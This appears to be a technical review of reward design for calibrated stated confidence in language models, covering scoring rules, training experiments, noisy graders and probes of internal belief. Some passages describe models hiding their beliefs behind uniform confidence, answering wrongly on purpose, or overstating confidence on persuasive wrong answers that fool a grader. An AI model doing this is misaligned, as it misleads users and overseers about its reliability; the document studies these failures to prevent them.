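| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
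| Log, with a floor | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

Both runs with the division left the model with a worse Brier score than before training. Unusable forecasts, which each receive the worst possible score of 2, explain roughly half of the gap in the Brier runs but almost none of it in the log runs. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both models gave usable forecasts, the difference in Brier score remained statistically significant for both rewards, but the difference in top-choice accuracy did not. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the models trained with the division were more confident. These tests account for chance differences between questions, but not between training runs.

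In a longer run without the division, AlphaBet's Brier score improved to 0.626, and its top choice was correct on 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. To find out why, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles found by the original model and by the trained one. With the same articles, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the original's. Using the trained model's articles instead of the original's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore improved the model's stated probabilities much more than its search for evidence, which fits the Brier rule's weak reward for research.

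### When the distortion isn't overconfidence

The division distorts the target whenever scores vary more under one outcome than another. Ye and colleagues prove that it makes a forecast more extreme if the scores vary least under the most likely outcome and most under the least likely one. This is usually the case once a model's reports are roughly honest. If the scores don't follow this pattern, the division can flatten the forecast or move probability to the wrong outcome.

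Early in training, a model's reports may not be close to honest. If its belief is 70% but its reports cluster around 30%, the formula gives a target of 50%, which is too cautious. But the target rises as the reports rise, so the reports pass the honest value of 70% and continue towards 100%.

With three outcomes, the division can change which one the model is trained to rate most likely. Suppose the honest forecast is 50%, 30% and 20%, but the model currently gives each outcome about a third. Its sampled forecasts differ mainly in the probability they give the first outcome, and they split the rest equally between the other two. The Brier score then varies about twice as much across samples when the first outcome happens as when either of the others does. The division therefore roughly halves the first outcome's weight. After rescaling, the target is about 33%, 40% and 27%, so the update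 pushes the model towards naming the second outcome as the most likely.

The formula also assumes that every report in a group shares the same evidence and outcome. AlphaBet's groups shared an outcome, but each sample did its own search, so the formula applies to that training only approximately. A model answering ordinary questions may give several different answers in one group, some right and some wrong. The program then divides the rewards for both by the same number, which should weaken the distortion. The distortion should be strongest on questions where the model always gives the same answer, including those where it always makes the same mistake.

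## How well calibrated are models trained on these rewards?

Models rewarded with a proper scoring rule often state confidence within 10 percentage points of their accuracy on questions like those they trained on, but the gap averages about 20 points on unfamiliar tasks. Most of the rewards in these experiments could go negative. Adding a constant to make them one-sided would have produced the same models, because training subtracted an average from the rewards.

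### Adding a Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a trivia set in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They trained one copy on the right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score and, for comparison, another on the right-or-wrong reward alone. They then repeated the experiment on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

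| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HotpotQA* | | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *Mathematics* | | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
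| Right-or-wrong minus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| The same, after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The confidence reward reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, if at all, since each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The calibration error of 0.03 is about as low as this test can measure, because with 1,000 questions even a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 0.03 by chance.

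Most of the improvement came from lowering the model's confidence overall. The right-or-wrong model gave confidence near 100% almost every time, so its Brier score was the same as its error rate, 0.37. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored only a little better, at 0.21, so its confidence was moderately good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The separation was better on test questions with missing paragraphs, where its Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.247 for always stating its average accuracy on those questions.

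The comparison is somewhat unfair because the right-or-wrong model had never practised stating its confidence. But when Damani and colleagues prompted it to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the other model to skip this analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. The reward therefore affected calibration much more than the prompt did.

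The warm-up in the last row of the table was meant to improve the model's written analysis of its mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had commented on the weak points of a solution. This improved calibration but cut accuracy on new tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with a calibration error of 0.21, so most of the lost accuracy came from this formatting error.

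Results vary across other models and tasks. On HotpotQA, the reward cut calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward on other tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.02 on medical diagnosis and from 0.48 to 0.13 on a harder version of HotpotQA, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on short programming tasks. A proper reward therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, even on the task used for training.

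### New kinds of question

The average of 0.21 on new tasks combines errors in opposite directions. The next table gives the calibration error on each of the six sets for models trained on HotpotQA. The accuracy column is for the model trained with the Brier score, and the last column is for a separate classifier, discussed below.

| Question set | Accuracy | Right-or-wrong minus Brier | Right-or-wrong | Right-or-wrong plus classifier |
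|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

On SimpleQA, the model trained with the Brier score was right 12% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.34 suggests it stated about 46% confidence on average. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time but seems to have stated only about 61% confidence. It was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where it was about as accurate as on HotpotQA. The model seems to have learned a range of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little for much harder or easier questions.

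The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards looks better calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its confidence is near 100% on every question and it answers nearly all the questions in that dataset correctly.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets it often exceeded 100%, though by less than the right-or-wrong model's total did.

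The stated numbers can still be useful on new tasks. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the model gives the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the right-or-wrong model. Weighting votes by confidence also produced more accurate answers than a simple majority vote. A developer could correct the overall level of confidence on a new task by grading a few hundred answers, but this wouldn't make the model better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

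### Would an offset have changed the results?

Adding 1 to every score would make the reward in these experiments one-sided. It wouldn't have changed any update, because Damani and colleagues used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.

Tan and colleagues also subtracted the average without dividing. Neither group compared two rewards that differed only by an offset, but the offset would have had no effect with these algorithms. The comparison would be more informative for methods that subtract nothing or that filter answers.

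The developer must add the offset to the reward for every response, including those the program can't read. Tan and colleagues treated an unreadable confidence as the worst possible one. If 1 were added to the reward above, an unreadable response would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with certainty.

Damani and colleagues tested one reward that never went negative. It gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on new tasks, much worse than with the Brier score. This reward can only teach a model to answer when its confidence is above 50% and abstain when it is below, so the poor result is weak evidence about one-sided rewards in general.

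### Proper rewards that lean

Tan and colleagues designed a series of proper rewards that penalize overstated and understated confidence differently. Their "overconfidence" rewards have more curvature at low confidence, which penalizes overstating less than understating by the same amount. Their "underconfidence" rewards do the opposite. In both families, a higher number means a stronger asymmetry. The reward at the far end of the series comes from averaging penalties over every answer-or-abstain threshold, and they call it a hybrid of the Brier and log scores.

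The next table shows how much a model loses on average if it believes its answer is 70% likely to be right but reports 50% or 90% instead of 70%. Under every reward, a right answer stated with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0.

| Reward | Loss from reporting 50% | Loss from reporting 90% | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | −0.17 |
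| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | −0.59 |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | −1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −1.69 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | No limit |

An offset can make the first four rewards one-sided. For the hybrid, the developer would also have to limit the stated confidence. For example, if 100% counted as 99.5%, an offset of about 4.3 would be enough.

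Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own chance of being right will lean towards the mistake with the smaller penalty. That can't be the whole explanation. If a model thinks its chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, reporting the average, 70%, maximizes its expected reward under every proper reward.

Unequal penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence do matter when the model's reports are noisy. Suppose its belief is 70% but its reports always land 20 points above or below some central value. The best central value is about 63.5% under Underconfidence-4 and about 74% under Overconfidence-4. Incomplete training can also bias reports, because a model that starts out overconfident will stay that way for longer if the penalty for overconfidence is small.

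Tan and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. For "Reduced HotpotQA", they removed two of each question's ten paragraphs, sometimes including ones needed for the answer.

| Model and questions | Right-or-wrong | Over-1000 | Over-4 | With Brier | Under-4 | Hybrid |
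|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, BigMath | 32 | 18 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, DeepMath | 57 | 8 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 33 | 33 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, reduced HotpotQA | 55 | 23 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3, reduced HotpotQA | 38 | 33 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Gemma 4, reduced HotpotQA | 59 | 39 | 9 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3, DeepMath | 45 | 10 | 19 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The first three rewards generally left models more overconfident than the others did. Overconfidence shows little consistent change from the Brier column onwards, and even the hybrid reward left Qwen3 overconfident by 18 points on reduced HotpotQA.

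The results for Overconfidence-1000 may have more to do with its weak incentive than with its one-sidedness. The models were overconfident by 43 to 74 points before training, and the reward may have been too weak to correct this. A model that is 70% confident in an answer loses, on average, less than 0.01 by claiming certainty under this reward, compared with 0.09 under the Brier score.

Tan and colleagues single out the last row as an exception. Two milder rewards that the table omits, Overconfidence-1 and Underconfidence-1, left Qwen3 overconfident by 27 and 35 points there, so the results don't follow the expected order. They attribute this to a high rate of badly formatted outputs, which lowered accuracy and distorted its comparison with confidence. Accuracy in that row ranged from 45% to 74% across the rewards in the series, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lean.

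Stronger penalties for overconfidence can also slow learning. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5 reached 42.4% accuracy with the right-or-wrong reward, 40.6% with the Brier score included and 26.4% with the hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that the hybrid at first favours low-confidence responses. These are less likely to be right, so the model gets fewer correct answers to learn from.

A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. On BigMath, Qwen2.5 trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of only 0.02, but its confidence was 19 points too high on the hardest third of the problems and 9 points too low on the easiest third. These errors aren't necessarily a failure of honesty, because the difficulty labels came from another model's success rate, which Qwen2.5 had no access to.

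Reduced HotpotQA is a fairer test because a model can notice that a paragraph is missing. When both necessary paragraphs were missing, Qwen2.5 was right 20% of the time but stated about 34% confidence. When both were present, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

### Other ways to reward confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a clipped log score, which is bounded, so adding a constant can make it one-sided. If the clipping applies to the stated confidence, the score is strictly proper between the clipping limits. The method rewards only how well the stated confidence matches whether the answer is correct, so a model trained this way can learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

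One way to prevent this is to train only the part of the response that states the confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a version of this with the Brier score, starting from their right-or-wrong model and training only its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained the whole response on both rewards. On new tasks, the errors were 0.25 and 0.21 respectively. Training the confidence separately therefore works fairly well, and it doesn't change how the answers are trained.

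Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, reward a small gap between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward isn't proper, because it uses the absolute gap instead of its square. Suppose the accuracy measure is the share of eight independent attempts that succeed, and each has a 70% chance of success. The best report is then 75%, the median result. If all eight attempts instead give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the best report is 100%. Adding 1 to the reward, which runs from −1 to 0, would make it one-sided but not proper.

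When all thresholds are weighted equally, behaviourally calibrated training uses rewards from the tables above. Its credit version is the Brier combination, apart from scale, and its penalty version is the hybrid, so Tan and colleagues' experiments compare these two rewards. The resulting models were about equally well calibrated, but the credit version produced more accurate models in most settings and has a lowest possible reward.

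Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. This reward is strictly proper for each confidence, and adding 1 makes it one-sided. The table shows calibration error for the answer the model ranked first.

| Questions | One answer, right-or-wrong | One answer, with Brier | Three answers, right-or-wrong | Three answers, with Brier |
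|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

On HotpotQA, calibration was much worse when the model was asked for three answers than when it was asked for one. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. Training didn't fix this. One reason may be that the penalty was small. The three confidences together were about 44 points too high, but if this excess were spread evenly, it would reduce expected reward by only about 0.02, while each additional right answer would add 1.

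For longer texts, Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues in which the model states a confidence for each sentence. A log score then rewards or penalises the stated confidence, depending on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. The score is strictly proper for each sentence but has no lower limit, so making it one-sided requires a limit on confidence as well as an offset. The developer should add the offset once per response, so that the model isn't rewarded for padding.

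The table summarises these rewards.

| Reward | Strictly proper? | Lowest value | Can it become one-sided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier | Yes | −1 | Yes, by adding 1 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Within its limits, if they apply to the report | Depends on the limit | Yes |
| Averaged penalties (hybrid) | Yes | None | Only with a limit on the report |
| Absolute gap (Ma and colleagues) | No | −1 | Yes, but it stays improper |
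| Three answers (Puri and colleagues) | Yes, for each confidence | −1 | Yes, by adding 1 |
| Log score for each sentence | Yes, for each sentence | None | Only with a limit on the report |

Researchers are still developing the Brier combination. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

### Training a separate classifier

A developer can avoid the problem of reward design by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from the model given right-or-wrong rewards, along with whether each answer was correct. On HotpotQA, the second model had a calibration error of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the model that stated its own confidence.

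In mathematics, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, it gave the right one a higher probability 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained with the Brier score. The version with a warm-up also reached 78%.

On new tasks, the classifier's average calibration error was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.21 for stated confidence. The difference came entirely from SimpleQA, and across the other five sets the classifier averaged 0.16 and stated confidence 0.18. The evidence doesn't show that either approach is better calibrated in general. Stated confidence did rank answers better, placing the right answer above the wrong one in 68% of pairs, compared with 58% for the classifier.

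The classifier requires the developer to train and run a second large model. A version that needs less compute applies a linear formula to the first model's internal state. Its calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on new tasks.

The classifier has one clear advantage for a developer whose reward signal can't go below zero. Its training needs only a record of which answers were right, not the reward signal, so the developer can use the log score or any other proper penalty. Antunes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the right tool when a developer can see only the outcome of the action a model took. Stated confidence usually isn't such a case, because once a grader has marked an answer, a program can calculate the score for every confidence from 0% to 100%, including those the model didn't state.

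*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model outputs its confidence as a number that the program can adjust directly, instead of writing it as text. This design would not require a second large model.

### Larger models and answers that are hard to check

Overconfidence fell in the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models, so this result is the most likely to hold elsewhere. The remaining error varied too much between models and tasks to predict it for a new model or task. These models had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. The best evidence from a larger model comes from AlphaBet, a forecaster that searches the news. Its Brier score also improved when its developers trained it without dividing by the standard deviation.

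Training also doesn't always work. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, its accuracy improved at first and then collapsed under every reward they tested, including the right-or-wrong reward. In several runs with Qwen2.5, average confidence settled at about 10% while accuracy kept rising. In one example, the model wrote that a source directly supported its answer but gave a confidence of 10, probably because it had read the scale as running from 0 to 10. Most reruns didn't repeat the problem, and the published results come from the reruns.

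In nearly all of these experiments, a program could check answers against a key or by running the code. Even then, the model learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the answer key lists an actor's nationality as "Lithuanian-born French". The model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and an exact comparison would mark that wrong.

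In the medical experiment, the answer key for each patient is a list of plausible conditions. A calibrated confidence of 40% in tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on the list, and the chance that the patient has it could be much lower.

A less reliable grader would shift the model's stated confidence further. If the grader rejected one in ten right answers at random and never accepted a wrong one, a model that was 90% sure of an answer would do best by stating 81%. Its confidence would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who checked it with the same grader.

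## Is a calibrated report an honest one?

A calibrated report isn't always honest. A model can state confidence that exactly matches its overall accuracy while hiding what it knows about each answer. It can also honestly report a belief that is wrong. A proper reward discourages hiding, but it compares the stated number only with the grader's verdict, so it can't show where the number came from.

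### Calibration, information and honesty

Suppose four models answer the same questions and each gets 60% right. On one half of the questions they are right 90% of the time, and on the other half 30% of the time.

| What the model believes | What it states | ECE | Brier score | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | Yes |
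| 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | No |
| 100% for one half, 50% for the other | 100% and 50% | 0.15 | 0.175 | Yes |

The first three models are equally well calibrated, but the second has the best Brier score of the three, as in the ten-answer example in the first section. The fourth model is overconfident on both halves, yet it scores better than the first because it reports different confidence for the two kinds of question.

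The first and third models both state 60% every time, so no score based only on reports and outcomes can distinguish them. A proper reward gives the third model an incentive to state its beliefs, since doing so would raise its expected Brier reward from 0.76 to 0.85. But detecting that it misreports them requires other evidence of what it believes.

A reward can also favor informative confidences without requiring them to be calibrated. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 reward by Luo and colleagues based on the *risk-coverage curve*, which tracks a model's error rate as it answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Only the order of the confidences affects this curve. The second model would score just as well by stating 2% and 1%, so the reward isn't proper.

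### Why low ECE makes a bad reward

A developer who wants calibrated models might reward low ECE directly. For a single answer, ECE is the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Rewarding a small gap can favour claiming certainty, as Ma and colleagues' reward did in the previous section.

Calculating the ECE over a batch favours uninformative reports instead. Replacing every stated confidence in any batch with the batch's average confidence turns the ECE into the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. This gap can't be larger than the original ECE, because overconfidence in one group can now cancel underconfidence in another. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that the same replacement never raises the error under other standard calibration measures either.

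With 100 answers split evenly between the two kinds of question in the table, the second model's honest reports have an average ECE of about 0.04 because of chance. If it stated 60% every time, the average would be about 0.03. Hartline and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every answer has a different probability between one third and two thirds. Each honest report then forms a group of one, so the gap between the report and the outcome is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero in a large sample.

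Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can cheat more actively. In an example from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), a forecaster says 50% for an uncertain event. If the event happens, the forecaster also says 50% for a second event that certainly won't happen. Half of the events given 50% have now happened, so the ECE is zero, although the second forecast was a lie.

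Hartline and colleagues propose a calibration measure that honest reports minimise. It splits the reports at a confidence level and adds up the differences between report and outcome on each side. It squares the two totals, adds them, divides by the square of the number of answers, and averages the result over all possible splits. If 100 questions are drawn at random from the two kinds in the table, honest reports score 0.0015 on average and a constant report of 60% scores 0.0024. For a single answer, the measure is the Brier score.

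The guarantee doesn't hold in every setting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when forecasts are made in sequence, no measure can be exactly truthful and also separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones in the way a calibration measure should. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no questions can stop being truthful when applied to the stated confidence on questions with several possible answers, and it offers a corrected version. A developer training on single answers can avoid these problems by using a proper score as the reward and ECE only for evaluation.

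### When the grader makes mistakes

As in the last example of the previous section, a model trained with a proper reward does best by stating the chance that the grader will pass its answer. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model with belief p then expects its answer to pass with probability

0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

The best report is 0.27 when the belief is 0.20, and 0.865 when the belief is 0.90. The grader's errors push the best report above the belief when the belief is under two thirds, and below it when the belief is over two thirds. The best report is never below 0.10 or above 0.95.

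If the developer knows both error rates, the simplest remedy is to convert each report back by subtracting 0.10 and dividing by 0.85. Another is to correct the reward itself, so that the model does best by stating its belief about the truth. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this. If f(c) and g(c) are the rewards a perfect grader would give for right and wrong answers, the corrected rewards for this grader are

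pass: (0.90 · f(c) − 0.05 · g(c)) / 0.85

fail: (0.95 · g(c) − 0.10 · f(c)) / 0.85.

A right answer passes 95% of the time. Averaging the rewards for passing and failing, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels the g(c) terms and leaves f(c). For a wrong answer, which passes 10% of the time, the f(c) terms cancel and leave g(c). The expected reward is therefore the same as with a perfect grader, and a model with belief 0.20 does best by reporting 20%.

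Under the Brier rule with rewards from 0 to 1, the correction widens the range to about −0.12 to 1.12. A report of 100% has f = 1 and g = 0, so it earns 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, for a pass and −0.10/0.85, or about −0.12, for a fail. A report of 0% earns about −0.06 for a pass and 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, for a fail. Liu and Chen define their scores as non-negative, but this formula can produce negative rewards even when the original rule doesn't.

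A one-sided scheme therefore needs a further offset of about 0.12. If the rewards must also stay at or below 1, the developer has to divide them by about 1.24, which weakens every incentive by about a fifth. Replacing the negative rewards with zero instead would bring back the problems of a floor. Any model with a belief above about 86% would then do best by claiming certainty.

Less reliable graders weaken the incentive more. If a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, the corrected rewards run from −0.6 to 1.6, and rescaling them to fit between 0 and 1 removes more than half of the incentive. The corrected rewards also become noisier as the two error rates approach a total of 100%. When the total reaches 100%, the verdict carries no information and the correction formula divides by zero.

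The developer has to estimate the error rates, for example by checking a sample of verdicts by hand. Liu and Chen show that the developer can also estimate them from how often two or three graders agree, given enough questions and knowledge of whether more than half of the answers are right. This works only if the graders' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Language models that learned the same misconception would agree with one another and look more reliable than they are.

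Even accurate average error rates don't help if the model can tell which wrong answers will pass. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of being right and is subject to the average error rates, so it has a 52.5% chance of passing. Another has a 20% chance of being right but is so persuasive that it would pass 60% of the time if wrong, which gives it a 67% chance of passing overall. The correction uses the average rates for both, so the model gets more reward by giving the persuasive answer and overstating its confidence.

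### Looking for the belief behind the number

To tell whether a model's stated confidence is honest, researchers have to compare it with something else. One option is a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether its answer is right.

Probes often find information that ordinary models leave out of their reports. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, so their stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Probes on the same questions rank a right answer above a wrong one in roughly 60% to 80% of pairs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likewise recovers a well-calibrated probability from inside a forecaster whose stated probabilities are overconfident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness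 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy and stated confidence vary along perpendicular directions in the internal activity of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

These findings suggest that models like the third one in the table exist. But researchers fit a probe using the correct answers, so the probe may pick up information the model never uses.

Changing the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, produces its stated confidence. The information gathers at the line break just after the answer, before the model writes its confidence. When they copied the activity at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying it from another high-confidence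 answer didn't have this effect. The probabilities of the answer's words explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity after the answer explained 38%. So the stated confidence comes partly from an evaluation the model has already made, though that evaluation may be inaccurate.

A belief should also guide what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and later offered them the option to abstain. They measured confidence from the probability that the model gave its chosen option and from the confidence it stated. Each measure helped predict abstentions even after they accounted for the other, although stated confidence was worse at identifying right answers.

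In Gemma, they also pushed internal activity towards a "low-confidence" or "high-confidence" pattern, which moved the abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. They attribute about two thirds of this effect to changes in confidence. But they built the patterns by comparing the model's preference for its best answer with its preference for abstaining, and their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining. Some of the effect may therefore come from pushing the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

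### Bets, decisions and repeated attempts

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one underlying belief could explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts posed the same decision in different words, so they should lead to the same choice. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that would win two points or lose one.

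The strongest models mostly acted on the probabilities they stated. A single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the model's other responses combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. Their stated probabilities were still directionally right, but a user couldn't assume the models acted on those exact numbers.

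Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions reveal information that its stated probability leaves out. They asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test found that the diagnosis helped predict whether the patient had the condition, even after accounting for the stated probability. On average, including the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the discrepancy, so a calibrated probability can still leave out information the model uses.

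They also told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error. This changed the numbers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 no more than asking the same question twice did. An honest model would respond this way, but so would a model that ignores stated incentives.

Other tests find reports that can't all be honest beliefs. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four options of which only one could be right. Their confidences added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had supposedly given the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the model had. The facts were the same in both cases, so the reported confidence depended partly on who had supposedly given the answer. The inconsistencies can also be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses contradictions between a model's forecasts to construct bets that make money whatever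 happens. Against GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, the guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the stake.

Another check is to run a model several times on the same question. Damani and colleagues found that training with the Brier score made stated confidence vary less between attempts that reached the same answer. This is encouraging, but a model that always stated 60% wouldn't vary at all. Agreement between the answers isn't a direct measure of belief either, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

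Some variation in a model's reported confidence is compatible with honesty. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A model may therefore reach different beliefs on different attempts and report each one honestly, so a fair test of honesty should compare a report with decisions that follow the same reasoning.

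### Honest report or learned mapping?

A model's calibrated reports may come from a learned mapping between types of question and confidence levels, since the program only scores the stated number against a verdict. A model can score well by learning that it usually gets obscure dates wrong and simple arithmetic right, without using any internal sign of whether it knows a particular date. The poor calibration on unfamiliar tasks described in the previous section fits this account.

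Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether models have special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama even at judging Llama's answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A smaller model trained on the records of eight models did better than models each trained on a single model's record.

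*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a similar example from earlier work by Comsa and Shanahan. A model seemed to detect its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its text is. But a different model could estimate the temperature just as well from the first model's output.

The case for honest reports is that a proper reward gives the model a higher expected reward for using any extra information it has. In the table at the start of this section, a model that learns only its average accuracy loses 0.09 of expected reward per answer. If an internal signal could help it distinguish the two halves of the questions, training should reinforce reports that use the signal.

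Such signals seem to exist for some questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like Xiao and colleagues' can miss them because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their experiments, pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one of the two got right, probes of a model's own activity predicted its correctness about 5% better than probes of another model's activity. They found no such advantage in mathematics. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of it.

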